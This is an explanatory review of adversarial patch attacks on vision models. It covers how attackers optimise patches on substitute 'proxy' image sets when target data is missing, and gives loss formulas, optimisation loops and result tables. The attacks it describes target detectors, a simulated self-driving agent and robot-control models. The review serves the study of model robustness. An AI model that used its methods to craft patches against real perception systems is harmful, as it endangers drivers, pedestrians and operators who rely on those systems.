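# Adversarial patches designed on proxy images: what replaces the target data, and how similar it must be

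## Adversarial patches and the data an attacker may lack

An adversarial patch is a small pattern, printed on paper or pasted into an image file, that makes a computer-vision model fail on almost any image containing it. The patch covers a limited region, but its pixels may take any value, so most patches are easy to see. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, introduced the idea with image classifiers, models that give a whole image one label. They photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, and the classifier labelled the picture "banana" with 97% confidence. When they added a printed sticker to the table and took the photograph again, the label changed to "toaster", with 99% confidence.

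Models have improved over the past nine years but are still vulnerable to adversarial patches. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) made a separate patch for each of eleven recent models. Some were object detectors, which draw boxes around the things they recognise, and others were vision-language models, which take a written prompt along with the picture. When pasted over the middle of a person, the patches stopped the models from locating that person in 9.2% to 78.3% of the images counted, depending on the model.

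For each of those patches, Liang and colleagues had the model itself and pictures from the same collections as the test pictures. An attacker outside a laboratory may well have the model but no such pictures.

### One pattern for many images

Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Carpet-bombing patch*, write the placing of a patch as

x_δ = x ⊙ (1 − m) + δ ⊙ m

Here x is the clean image, an array of pixel values between 0 and 1, and δ is an array of the same size that holds the patch. The mask m is 1 at every pixel the patch covers and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first term sets the covered pixels to zero, the second fills them with the patch, and x_δ is the resulting image. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) pastes patches of 50 × 50 pixels into images of 224 × 224. Such a patch covers 2,500 of 50,176 pixels, about 5%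 of the image, and the attacker chooses 7,500 numbers, three colour values for each covered pixel.

Universal perturbations came before adversarial patches. The attacker adds one faint pattern to the whole image, so the formula simplifies to x_δ = x + δ, with a cap on the size of δ. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) capped the change at 10 on a scale where the largest value in a typical image is about 250. A single pattern still changed the label that the classifier CaffeNet gave to 93.3% of new images. Both attacks fix one pattern in advance and use it on every image. But a patch can go on a T-shirt, while adding noise to every pixel requires access to the picture after the camera has taken it.

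To make one pattern work on pictures it has never met, Brown and colleagues optimised an average:

p̂ = arg max_p E_{x∼X, t∼T, l∼L} [ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

The operator A applies a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of scale, to the patch p and pastes it into the image x at location l. Pr(ŷ | …) is the probability that the classifier assigns to ŷ, the wrong label chosen by the attacker, and E is the average over random draws. In each round, a program draws an image, a transformation and a location, and pastes in the patch. It computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the probability changes with each patch pixel, and shifts the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the probability. Averaging over random positions, scales, rotations and lighting is called expectation over transformation (EoT). Without it, the optimisation can produce a patch that works in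 only one position. Liang and colleagues rotated their patches by up to 20 degrees either way and varied the brightness by up to 10%.

An attacker can invent T and L but has to obtain the images X. Brown and colleagues drew both their training and test images from ImageNet, a large public collection. They wrote that a patch needs no prior knowledge of the other items in the scene, but apart from some trials with printed patches, they tested it only on new images from the same collection.

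Later work gives reason for caution about "any scene". *IPG* (2025), which covers faster ways to generate patches, observes that a conventionally made patch depends on the images used to make it. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) rebuilt 59 object scenes and 28 driving scenes as three-dimensional models, embedded patches in them and moved a virtual camera around. Patches that succeeded in the original view often failed outside a narrow range of viewpoints and distances. A version of EoT that accounted for the scene's geometry widened that range.

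### What the attacker knows

An attacker may have, or lack, any of the following:

- the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, from which the attacker can compute gradients;
- its task, such as classifying pictures, drawing boxes around objects (detection) or labelling every pixel (segmentation);
- its training data;
- the target images, meaning the pictures on which the patch has to work.

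An attacker can easily have some of these without the others. Suppose a manufacturer downloads a public detector, trained on public photographs, and uses it on its own assembly line. An outsider can get the weights, the task and the training data in an afternoon without seeing any target images. A hospital might instead publish sample scans but keep its model private.

The terms "white-box" and "black-box" usually describe the attacker's access to the model, without specifying what images the attacker has. Labarbarie and colleagues, whose own patch requires neither the task nor the target images, note that "black box" usually means that the network is unknown. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), on patches against robot-control models, calls access white-box when the attacker has the model's gradients and black-box when the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the predicted actions. In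 *IPG*, white-box means knowledge of the model's parameters, architecture and weights.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency, uses "white-box" more strictly, for an attacker who knows the training data as well as the model. It classes an attacker who has the parameters but not the training data as "gray-box". But this distinction depends on the training data, while in the assembly-line case the attacker lacks the target images. It is simpler to use white-box and black-box only for access to the weights, and to describe access to the target images separately. An attack can then be white-box even if the attacker has no target images.

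*Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, points out that anyone who knows a model's task also knows roughly what its training data looked like. For example, a network that tells animals apart must have been trained on pictures of those animals. The attacker on the assembly line can likewise guess that the data shows conveyor belts and metal parts, but whether such a guess is good enough has to be tested.

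### Two jobs for substitute pictures

An attacker can use substitute images to train a model. *Wild Patterns* describes an attacker who lacks the target model, gathers data from a similar source and trains a surrogate classifier on it, hoping that inputs that fool the surrogate will also fool the target. An attacker who already has a model can instead use substitute images to optimise the patch against it, in which case they replace X in the formula above. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, called a set of images used in this second way a proxy dataset, and used one to compute universal perturbations without the original training images.

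How similar the proxy must be is a question about the second job, and it is best tested with the model held fixed. The data gap is the attack success lost because the proxy dataset differs from the target images. The model gap is the additional success lost when the attacker must also work on a surrogate model, measured with the images held fixed.

Research on black-box attacks has often failed to separate a lack of access to the target's training data from a lack of access to the target model. *Breaking Dataset Boundaries* (Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi, 2025) examined attacks that had been presented as working across datasets. Their designers had optimised them on outside pictures but computed the loss with a surrogate classifier trained on the supposedly unknown dataset, so the attacks still drew on knowledge of the target data. With ImageNet classifiers as surrogates instead, one of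 these methods steered fewer than 2% of images to the chosen class when the targets were classifiers of birds, aircraft and cars. The paper's own method, a faint perturbation of the whole image, steered between 4.8% and 21.1%. These figures combine the effects of a data gap and a model gap, so they cannot be used to measure either one separately.

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, sorted 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers by the attacker's access to the model and, separately, by the quality and quantity of the attacker's data. Quality meant how much the data overlapped with the model's training distribution, and quantity meant whether there was enough to train a decent model. They found no attack that assumed plentiful data from a dissimilar source. They considered this perhaps the most relevant case in practice, because almost nobody can sample from a private collection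 but anyone can download millions of roughly similar pictures.

### Measuring the damage

Accuracy is the share of pictures a classifier labels correctly. It is a suitable measure for untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong output. A targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong output, so a fall in accuracy does not show whether it worked.

Detectors need a more elaborate score, because they can miss an object, misclassify it or put the box in the wrong place. A predicted box counts as correct if its class is right and it overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is measured as intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, and a common threshold is 0.5. Lowering the confidence a box needs in order to count lets the detector find more of the true objects (higher recall), but usually also produces more false boxes (lower precision). The area under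 the precision-recall curve is the average precision for one class, and the mean over all classes is the mean average precision, or mAP. For segmentation, researchers usually report intersection over union itself, computed on pixels and averaged over classes.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts in which the attack does what its designer intended. That may be a missed person in one experiment and a stationary car in another, so two success rates are comparable only if the goals match. The fooling ratio has a tighter definition. With k(x) for the label the model gives to image x, N for the number of images and 1[…] for a quantity that is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise:

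untargeted fooling ratio = (1/N) Σ 1[k(x_δ) ≠ k(x)]

targeted fooling ratio = (1/N) Σ 1[k(x_δ) = t]

where t is the chosen wrong label. The untargeted version compares the model with its own earlier output and ignores the truth, so one cannot convert it into a loss of accuracy. If a patch takes a classifier from 80 correct answers in 100 to 10, the fooling ratio could be anything from 70% to 100%, depending on which labels changed. Targeted ratios start from a much lower floor: among 1,000 classes, a label picked at random would hit t once in a thousand tries.

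A patch also hides whatever lies behind it. Liang and colleagues therefore first pasted a gray square of the same size over each person and kept only the images on which the model still located the person. Their success rate is the share of these images on which the real patch caused a failure. An ordinary attack success rate (ASR) would also count failures that the gray square alone could have caused. The correction matters most for models that draw tight boxes, since these lose the most overlap when the middle of a person is covered.

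### The standard picture collections

Most of the experiments use a handful of public datasets, and their pictures look quite different from one another.

- ImageNet: photographs from the web, usually with one main object, in 1,000 classes that run from dog breeds to toasters. Its validation set has 50,000 images.
- PASCAL VOC: ordinary snapshots with boxes around 20 kinds of object, among them people, cars, cats and chairs.
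- COCO: busier everyday scenes, such as kitchens, streets and sports fields, with 80 kinds of object, often several to a picture.
- Cityscapes: views from a car driving through mostly German cities, 2,048 × 1,024 pixels each. *OmniPatch* (2026), which attacks segmentation models on it, gives 2,975 training images and 19 classes, with a label for every pixel.
- INRIA Person: photographs of people standing or walking, mostly outdoors and at full length. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) counts it, with COCO, as one of the two main datasets for attacks on detectors and defences against them.

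The popularity of datasets such as COCO is a problem for studying attackers who lack the target data. When a researcher optimises a patch on one part of COCO and tests it on another, the experiment's design leaves almost no gap between the attacker's data and the target data.

### Pictures out of reach

Data from real targets is often less accessible. Gonçalves and colleagues note that medical, financial and other personal data is kept confidential, and factories have commercial reasons to keep their inspection images private too. Suya and colleagues suggest that an attacker on a medical classifier might use ImageNet instead, though its images are very unlike medical images. The problem is milder for biometric systems. An attacker on a face-recognition system may get a few faces photographed under the right conditions, but is unlikely to get thousands. Public datasets of the same body part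 also exist, and *CAAP* (2026) tests patches made on one palmprint dataset against another.

An attacker who knows roughly what the target camera records can also build a similar set of images. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) did this with the driving simulator CARLA, aiming to make a simulated self-driving car mistake pedestrians' printed T-shirts for a stop sign. They copied the camera set-up of Bench2Drive, a public dataset for driving agents, and recorded 1,517 images in five simulated towns, 1,213 for optimising the patch and 304 for checking it. The match was incomplete because every image showed clear weather at noon, while Bench2Drive varies the weather.

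They optimised the patch, disguised as a red camellia, on YOLOv5, a detector they could inspect. YOLOv5 detected a false stop sign in 32.57% of cases with the patch, against 0.66% with the plain flower. They then tested the patch on a different model, the driving agent Simlingo, in a sixth town absent from their images. The car never stopped when the patch was on one pedestrian or split between two pedestrians standing still. When the two walked alongside the car, it came to a full stop in 5 of 10 runs.

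The plain flower, split in the same way, stopped it in 3 of 10 runs, and unprinted shirts stopped it in 1 of 10. Ten runs are too few to distinguish five stops from three. The study shows that a small team can assemble a plausible substitute for the target images, but it is weak evidence that the optimised pixels added much to the effect of a red flower. The model also changed along with the town, so even a clear failure could have been caused by either the pictures or the surrogate.

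## Optimising a patch on proxy images

An attacker optimises a patch on proxy images with the same program they would use on the target images. The loss, which is the number the program is designed to raise or lower, determines whether the proxy images need labels, and what kind.

### The loop

One round of the optimisation has six steps.

1. Draw one or more images from the proxy dataset.
2. Insert the current patch into each of them, at a fixed or random position.
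3. Run the model on the patched images.
4. Compute the loss from the model's output or from its internal activations.
5. Use the gradient of the loss to move the patch's pixels a small step in the direction that helps the attack.
6. Clip the patch, setting any pixel value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.

The program then draws new images and starts again. The gradient changes only the patch, whereas in ordinary training it would change the model's weights, so the attacker can delete the proxy images after the last round. Clipping keeps the patch printable, since a value above 1 corresponds to no colour. Labarbarie and colleagues note that DPatch, an early attack on object detectors, did not clip its patches, which made them unsuitable for real-world use.

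The number of iterations and images varies widely. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, made ten patches, each with 5,000 updates on about 20 photographs, and summed the loss over three classifiers. By default, Labarbarie and colleagues started from a black patch and ran 100,000 iterations, using one image at a time for ten iterations each. Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, attacked models that control robots. They updated the patch four times on each of 3,500 batches of four images, averaging every update over eight random transformations.

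### What each loss needs from the pictures

For a classifier, the usual loss is the cross-entropy, −log Pr(y | x_δ), where y is the true label of the patched image x_δ. The loss is about 0.1 when the model gives the true label a probability of 90%, and about 4.6 when it gives 1%. An untargeted attack raises this loss. Computing it requires a label for every proxy image, and that label must be one of the classifier's classes. Images from another dataset may need relabelling. For example, PASCAL VOC has a single "dog" class, but an ImageNet classifier only has classes for breeds, so someone would have to name the breed in each VOC dog picture.

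Attacks on object detectors need more from their proxy images. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) made patches that stop the detector YOLOv2 from finding one kind of object, such as people or trains. YOLOv2 divides the picture into a grid and predicts boxes and class probabilities for each cell. Their loss adds up the cross-entropy of the chosen class over the cells where a true object of that class lies. A picture without such an object contributes nothing, so proxy images for this attack must contain objects of the chosen class and have their locations labelled. They had 643 suitable training images for people but only 36 for sheep.

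An attacker can avoid labelling the proxy images by using the model's predictions on the clean images as labels. A classifier predicts a class even for an image that fits none of its classes, so the attacker can still optimise the patch to change that prediction. This objective matches the untargeted fooling ratio, which measures how often the patch changes the prediction. It matches accuracy less well, because changing a wrong prediction may produce the right one. With a detector, the method also fails on any image in which the model detects nothing, since there is no detection to suppress.

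Proxy images are easier to find for a targeted attack because they need no labels. The attack minimises −log Pr(ŷ | x_δ), where ŷ is the label the attacker wants, and this loss does not involve the true label. The model must have the class ŷ, but the proxy images need not include it. Pintor and colleagues used 20 photographs from 20 different classes and excluded the target class, so a patch meant to produce "banana" was optimised without any photographs from the banana class. Their photographs came from ImageNet, as did the test images, so the experiment shows that a targeted patch needs few pictures, but not how well it would work with unsuitable ones.

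Some targeted attacks also need a set of pictures of the chosen class. In *Optimal Transport Based Adversarial Patch to Leverage Large Scale Attack Transferability*, for example, Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2024) pushed the internal activations of patched images towards those that real images of that class produce.

With a feature loss, an attacker can optimise a patch without labels or a chosen class. Most vision models consist of an encoder, which turns the image into a large array of activations called features, and some final layers, which turn the features into labels, boxes or a map of the scene. The attacker runs the encoder on each proxy image with and without the patch, and adjusts the patch to make the two sets of features as different as possible. The features of the unpatched image take the place of a label. The attacker does not have to know what the final layers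 do, because the loss does not use them.

This independence from the task has become more useful because many developers now build on the same public encoders. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) disrupted the features of widely used encoders and measured the harm to several tasks that depend on them. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes an attack that also disturbs attention, the weights a model uses to combine parts of an image. It too needs no true labels or knowledge of the task.

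The drawback is that the attacker cannot choose which wrong answer the model gives, because the patch only pushes features away from their original values. According to *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026), earlier attacks of this kind on pre-trained encoders were mainly untargeted and counted any change in the model's behaviour as a success.

### The carpet-bombing patch

Labarbarie and colleagues built their 2022 patch on a feature loss and then changed the pictures while holding the model fixed. They called it a carpet-bombing patch because it disturbs the features so heavily, without aiming at any particular output. The program looks for the patch δ that maximises

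L_feature(f, x, δ) = Σ_{l∈𝕃} Σ_{k∈K} ‖ (f_l(x_δ)_k − f_l(x)_k) ⊙ m_l ‖₂

The symbols have the following meanings:

- f is the encoder of the model under attack, x is a clean proxy image and x_δ is the same image with the patch inserted.
- 𝕃 is the set of layers the attacker has chosen to disturb, and l is one of them.
- f_l(x) is the output of layer l, a stack of grids called feature maps. K is the set of maps that count towards the loss, and f_l(x)_k is the k-th map.
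- m_l is a mask the size of one map, with 0 in the cells that the patch covers and 1 everywhere else. The mask m in the formula for inserting the patch has these values the other way round.
- ⊙ multiplies cell by cell, and ‖·‖₂ squares the entries, adds them up and takes the square root.

Suppose a feature map has only four cells, with the values 1, 0, 2 and 1 on the clean image and 5, 3, 2 and 5 on the patched one. The differences are 4, 3, 0 and 4. If the patch covers the first cell, the mask sets the first difference to 0, and the map contributes √(0 + 9 + 0 + 16) = 5 to the loss. The patch therefore has to disturb the features of parts of the image it does not cover. Without the mask, the program could raise the loss by drawing something striking in the patched area.

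Labarbarie and colleagues tested whether this works without knowledge of the task by attacking three models and comparing each result with that of a patch designed for the model's task. In this first comparison, they designed all the patches on the kind of images the model normally handles.

| Model and task | No patch | Task-specific patch | Carpet-bombing patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, classification on ImageNet (accuracy) | 76.06% | 0.17% | 0.69% |
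| YOLOv2, detection on PASCAL VOC (mAP) | 72.77% | 52.29% | 59.04% |
| BiSeNet, segmentation on Cityscapes (mean intersection over union) | 69.00% | 44.59% | 43.11% |

On classification and segmentation, the carpet-bombing patch did about as much damage as the specialised patches. On detection, it reduced performance by 13.73 points, two-thirds of the 20.48-point drop caused by Saha and colleagues' patch. The patch on the street scenes was 300 × 600 pixels, nearly 9% of the image, while the one for YOLOv2 covered less than 6%.

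The phrase "without knowledge of the task" refers to the loss. The attacker still had the weights of each model's own encoder, already adapted to its task, and made a new patch for each model. The researchers also tracked the effect of a patch designed for an ImageNet classifier as they turned that classifier into a detector, and it soon faded.

### Swapping the pictures

For the second experiment, Labarbarie and colleagues kept ResNet-50, YOLOv2 and their usual test images, but made new patches on other datasets. They tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures with patches made on VOC snapshots or Cityscapes street scenes, and YOLOv2 on VOC pictures with patches made on ImageNet or Cityscapes. The last column below gives each patch's mAP loss as a share of the loss caused by the patch made on VOC.

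| Patch made on | ResNet-50 accuracy on ImageNet | YOLOv2 mAP on VOC | Share of detection damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 76.06% | 72.77% | – |
| ImageNet | 0.69% | 64.33% | 61% |
| PASCAL VOC | 0.26% | 59.04% | 100% |
| Cityscapes | 0.48% | 63.10% | 70% |

The classification column reveals little about the data gap, because all three patches left the classifier with almost no correct answers and a better proxy could hardly have lowered accuracy further. The VOC-made patch even fooled the classifier more often than the ImageNet-made one, by 43 images in every 10,000. A smaller or weaker patch that left accuracy at 30% or 40% would have allowed a useful comparison.

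In object detection, the patch made on VOC images lowered YOLOv2's mAP by 13.73 points, compared with 9.67 for the Cityscapes-made patch and 8.44 for the ImageNet-made patch. The data gap was therefore 4.06 points for Cityscapes and 5.29 for ImageNet. An attacker with no VOC images still achieved about 70% of the VOC-made patch's effect with Cityscapes and 61% with ImageNet.

It is odd that Cityscapes did better than ImageNet. VOC has cats, sofas and aeroplanes as well as cars, so if variety or shared objects mattered most, ImageNet should have done better than Cityscapes, which has only street scenes. Like VOC pictures, street scenes show several objects at once, at different sizes. That could explain the result, but the experiment does not separate it from any other difference between the collections.

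The difference between the two proxies is also only 1.23 points, which may be due to chance. Labarbarie and colleagues give one result for each combination, with no repeated runs or error bars, so we can't tell how much the mAP would change if a second patch were made on the same images in a different order. The test set adds noise too, because mAP gives each of the 20 classes equal weight, however few images it has. When Saha and colleagues selected VOC pictures for the same kind of test, they had just 36 test images with sheep and 43 with cows. The data gaps of four and five points are more likely to be real than the ranking of the two proxies, though they also rest on single patches.

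The paper has no random-patch control either, so it does not separate the effect of the optimised pixels from the effect of covering the corner. For detection, Saha and colleagues ran such a control with the same detector, dataset, patch size and corner. They found an mAP of 76.04% without a patch, 76.33% with a white square and 76.20% with random noise, so covering the corner had almost no effect in their test. Their clean score differs from the later paper's 72.77%, so the two set-ups were not identical. But their optimised patch lowered mAP by 20.61 points in their own test and by 20.48 when Labarbarie and colleagues ran it again, which suggests that the set-ups were close enough for the control to apply to the later paper too.

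The paper's classification results allow an indirect check on how much accuracy is lost merely because the patch hides part of the picture. The ImageNet-made patch lowered the accuracy of a different classifier, ResNet-18, only from 70.14% to 62.99%. Hiding part of the picture should harm ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 to a similar degree, so it can hardly account for more than about seven of the 75 points that ResNet-50 lost.

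In both halves of the experiment, the target images came from the model's training dataset, so a proxy that differed from the target images also differed from the training data. Saha and colleagues had separated the two in a smaller test with another purpose. They took a YOLOv2 trained on VOC and made patches for it on KITTI, a collection of pictures taken from a car driving around a German city. On KITTI images, the patches reduced average precision from 59.0% to 31.8% for cars and from 51.7% to 34.2% for people. An attacker with the right target images can evidently do without the model's training data. Neither experiment tested how well a patch made on one dataset works on another when the model was trained on neither.

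### "Can not be too different"

Labarbarie and colleagues write that "of course, the two data sources can not be too different", but they do not test this. To find a limit, they would have needed at least one proxy that failed, and none did. All their proxies were ordinary colour photographs, and Cityscapes and VOC both contain many cars, buses, bicycles and people. Medical scans, drawings or plain textures would have been a harder test. The detection results do support the weaker claim that a patch is less effective when its proxy images come from a different source than the target data.

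An earlier study makes the stronger statement doubtful. In *A data independent approach to generate adversarial patches*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2021) made patches with no training pictures at all. They first made untargeted patches by disturbing the features at several layers of the network, then used these to make targeted ones. They report high success rates, including with printed patches. If a patch can work without any pictures, a badly matched proxy should do at least as well as no pictures, unless the wrong pictures steer the optimisation towards a worse patch.

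This work also qualifies the claim by Labarbarie and colleagues that nobody had explored making a patch on a proxy source before. They may be right in a narrow sense, since using no data is different from using other data. But by the time their paper appeared, it was no longer surprising that a patch could work without the training images.

### Later swaps

The largest set of comparisons came a year later, in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023), which attacked encoders that someone else would later use to build a classifier. The attacker had the encoder but knew neither its training data nor the later task. The researchers trained a small network to produce the patch instead of adjusting the pixels directly. The network's loss pushed the features of patched images away from those of clean ones, and also changed the images' fine texture. The patch covered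 3% of the image, in the bottom right corner.

They tested 14 training methods, each with one encoder trained on ImageNet and one on CIFAR10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. They made each attack twice, once with CIFAR10 as the proxy and once with ImageNet, and tried it on classifiers for four datasets, one of them consisting of German traffic signs. They also ran everything a second time with a faint universal perturbation in place of the patch. The following averages are for the encoders trained on ImageNet, over all 14 methods and all four test datasets:

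| Attack | ImageNet as proxy | CIFAR10 as proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Universal perturbation | 76.6% | 70.6% |
| Patch | 93.3% | 93.4% |

Zhou, Hu and colleagues conclude that their attack works better when the proxy resembles the encoder's training data and the target images. The six-point difference for the perturbation supports this, but there was no difference on average for the patch. With the encoders trained on CIFAR10, the difference for the patch was also small, at 88.1% with ImageNet as the proxy and 87.5% with CIFAR10.

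Many of these results seem to have hit a ceiling, so they don't show that the choice of proxy is unimportant. CIFAR10 has ten classes of equal size, so a patch that made the classifier give the same answer for every picture would change about 90% of its answers. A patch could hardly do better unless it caused different wrong answers for different pictures. For encoders trained on ImageNet, the success rates on CIFAR10 lie between 88% and 92%, and for nine of the 14 methods they are identical to two decimal places with both proxies. The most likely explanation is that both patches made the classifier assign almost every picture to one class. As with ResNet-50, we cannot tell which proxy was better when the attack is this strong.

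Zhou, Hu and colleagues also tried an ordinary patch, of the kind Brown and colleagues introduced, using the same CIFAR10 pictures. To compute its loss, they had to add final layers trained for ImageNet's classes to the encoder. They then tested both kinds of patch on classifiers for STL10, which also has ten classes. The ordinary patch succeeded in 34.6% to 79.0% of cases, depending on the encoder, and their own in 82.4% to 90.7%. A loss tied to one task seems to work less well on other tasks than a feature loss does. However, their own patch also used the generating network and the texture term, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

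Two other tests gave similar results. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024), a study of defences, includes attacks made on four proxy datasets, and the choice of dataset had little effect on the success rate. *BadPart* (2024) tests patches against models that estimate a quantity for every pixel, such as its distance from the camera. Patches made on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, did about as well against models trained on KITTI as patches made on KITTI. Both datasets show roads from a moving car, so the second result is better evidence that patches transfer between cities and cameras than that they transfer between subjects.

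Pang and colleagues made the most careful recent comparison. They attacked vision-language-action models, which choose a robot's next movement from a camera image and a written instruction. They optimised patches on the public vision-language model from which two of these models, OpenVLA and UniVLA, were built. This introduces a model gap, but the gap was the same for every proxy, so the comparison still shows the effect of changing the images. They optimised one set of patches on images from LIBERO, the simulated tasks on which the robots were tested, and another on images from BridgeData V2, a large collection of recordings of real robots.

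Pang and colleagues made five patches for each condition and report the average. They also tried random noise and a plain gray square of the same size. The table shows how often the robots completed their tasks. "Vision loss" is a pure feature loss, which needs only images.

| Patch | OpenVLA | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.75% | 93.08% |
| Random noise | 48.98% | 67.55% |
| Vision loss, made on LIBERO | 35.50% | 48.05% |
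| Vision loss, made on BridgeData V2 | 35.25% | 51.70% |

In the controls, a patch of random noise did more than half as much damage to both models as the optimised patch, perhaps because the patch appeared at random places and could hide the object the robot was meant to pick up. Only the remaining damage is due to the optimisation, so only that part can depend on the proxy images.

For UniVLA, the patch made on LIBERO lowered the success rate by 45.03 points and the patch made on BridgeData lowered it by 41.38, so the BridgeData patch seems to keep 92% of the effect. After subtracting the effect of random noise, the reductions are 19.50 and 15.85 points, and the share falls to 81%. For OpenVLA, the BridgeData patch lowered the success rate by a quarter of a point more than the LIBERO patch, but this difference is too small to interpret without a measure of how much the five patches varied.

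Pang and colleagues also tried a second loss, which produced more effective patches from proxy images than from the target's own data. This loss suppresses the model's internal evidence for the things an instruction mentions, such as a bowl, its colour or its position, so every proxy image needs an instruction or a description. Patches made with it on BridgeData V2 reduced OpenVLA's success rate to 36.92%, compared with 41.40% for patches made on LIBERO, the target's data. The larger size of BridgeData V2 explains part of this difference. When the researchers cut it down to the size of the LIBERO set, the success rate was 39.2%. They attribute the rest of the difference to the greater variety of objects and scenes in BridgeData V2's real recordings.

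## Why unrelated images can stand in for the target images

In 2020, before most of these experiments, Zhang and colleagues proposed an explanation for why proxy images can work so well. They studied universal perturbations and concluded that these perturbations have their own features, which are strong enough to determine the classifier's output, while the image underneath has about as much influence as random noise. If they are right, an attacker needs images only as a varied background, and their content hardly matters.

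### Comparing the image with the perturbation

The last layer of a classifier computes one number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the class with the largest logit becomes the label. Researchers often look only at the largest logit, but Zhang and colleagues used the logit vector, which lists the logits for all classes (1,000 for an ImageNet classifier).

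They measured the similarity of two logit vectors with the Pearson correlation coefficient:

r(X, Y) = cov(X, Y) / (σ_X σ_Y)

The covariance cov(X, Y) is positive if classes with above-average logits in X tend to have above-average logits in Y, and σ_X and σ_Y are the standard deviations of the two lists. The coefficient lies between −1 and 1. A coefficient of 1 means that one list is an increasing linear function of the other, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

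The test has four steps.

1. Run the classifier on the image a alone and record its logit vector L_a.
2. Run it on the perturbation b alone and record L_b.
3. Add the two together and record L_c for the sum, c = a + b.
4. Compute r(L_a, L_c) and r(L_b, L_c). The input with the higher correlation contributed more to the output.

A test of the method used 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs, each pair added together to make one image. In 445 pairs, the classifier VGG19 gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of those pairs, the photograph with the higher correlation was the one whose label matched.

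The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results for VGG19 and a photograph of a lorikeet, a kind of parrot.

| Added to the photograph | r with the photograph | r with the added input | Label of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a macaque | 0.88 | 0.41 | lorikeet |
| Random noise | 0.97 | 0.21 | lorikeet |
| Universal perturbation, untargeted | 0.14 | 0.84 | Yorkshire terrier |
| Universal perturbation, targeted at "sea lion" | 0.06 | 0.95 | sea lion |
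| Image-specific perturbation, untargeted | 0.95 | −0.01 | macaw |
| Image-specific perturbation, targeted at "sea lion" | 0.62 | 0.25 | sea lion |

Adding random noise to a photograph of a lorikeet left its logits almost unchanged. When a universal perturbation was added instead, the logits of the sum followed those of the perturbation and were almost unrelated to those of the photograph. The perturbation also dominated with a space shuttle image on ResNet152 and a water tower image on AlexNet, though the effect was weaker for the untargeted perturbations.

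Image-specific perturbations, which an attacker optimises for a single picture, behaved differently. The untargeted one changed the label of a lorikeet photograph to "macaw", even though the logits of the perturbed photograph still correlated at 0.95 with those of the clean one. The perturbation had almost no effect on the classifier by itself and worked only when added to that photograph. A proxy image would be little use for making such a perturbation, because the attacker needs the picture it will be added to.

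One extreme value can raise a Pearson coefficient, which weakens the correlations for targeted perturbations, because each is optimised to produce an extreme logit for its class. The untargeted perturbation is better evidence, because its correlation is still 0.84 with all the plotted logits of the sum within a few units of zero.

It is also unsurprising that a perturbation that works on nearly every image dominates nearly every image. The coefficient doesn't explain how such a faint pattern does this. In *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) point to neural networks' high sensitivity to high-frequency features, meaning fine detail such as edges and texture.

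### Four collections, one test set

If images are only a background, another collection should work as well as the training data. To test this, Zhang and colleagues made targeted perturbations for eight classes, including "sea lion", "fig" and "combination lock". They used the ImageNet training pictures and three proxies: COCO, PASCAL VOC and Places365, a large collection of pictures of scenes. They trained each perturbation for 1,000 updates on batches of 32 pictures and let it change a pixel by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. Minimizing the loss raised the chosen class's logit until it exceeded all the others by a fixed margin.

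Every perturbation was tested on ImageNet images. Each cell in the table below gives the targeted fooling ratio and then the untargeted one, as percentages averaged over the eight classes.

| Made on | AlexNet | GoogleNet | VGG16 | VGG19 | ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 48.6 / 89.9 | 59.9 / 77.7 | 75.0 / 92.5 | 71.6 / 91.6 | 66.3 / 80.8 |
| COCO | 47.2 / 89.9 | 59.8 / 76.8 | 75.1 / 92.2 | 68.8 / 91.6 | 65.7 / 79.9 |
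| PASCAL VOC | 46.9 / 88.9 | 58.9 / 76.7 | 74.7 / 92.2 | 68.8 / 90.5 | 65.2 / 79.1 |
| Places365 | 42.6 / 90.0 | 60.0 / 76.4 | 73.4 / 92.1 | 64.5 / 91.5 | 62.5 / 78.0 |

Averaged over the five networks, the data gap in the targeted ratio was 1.0 point for COCO, 1.4 for VOC and 3.7 for Places365. The targeted ratios lie between 43% and 75%, so there was room for a better or worse proxy to make a difference, unlike in the results for carpet-bombing patches on ResNet-50. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the "sea lion" attack five times, the targeted ratio had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 2.5 points, depending on the network. A one-point difference in a single column may therefore be chance.

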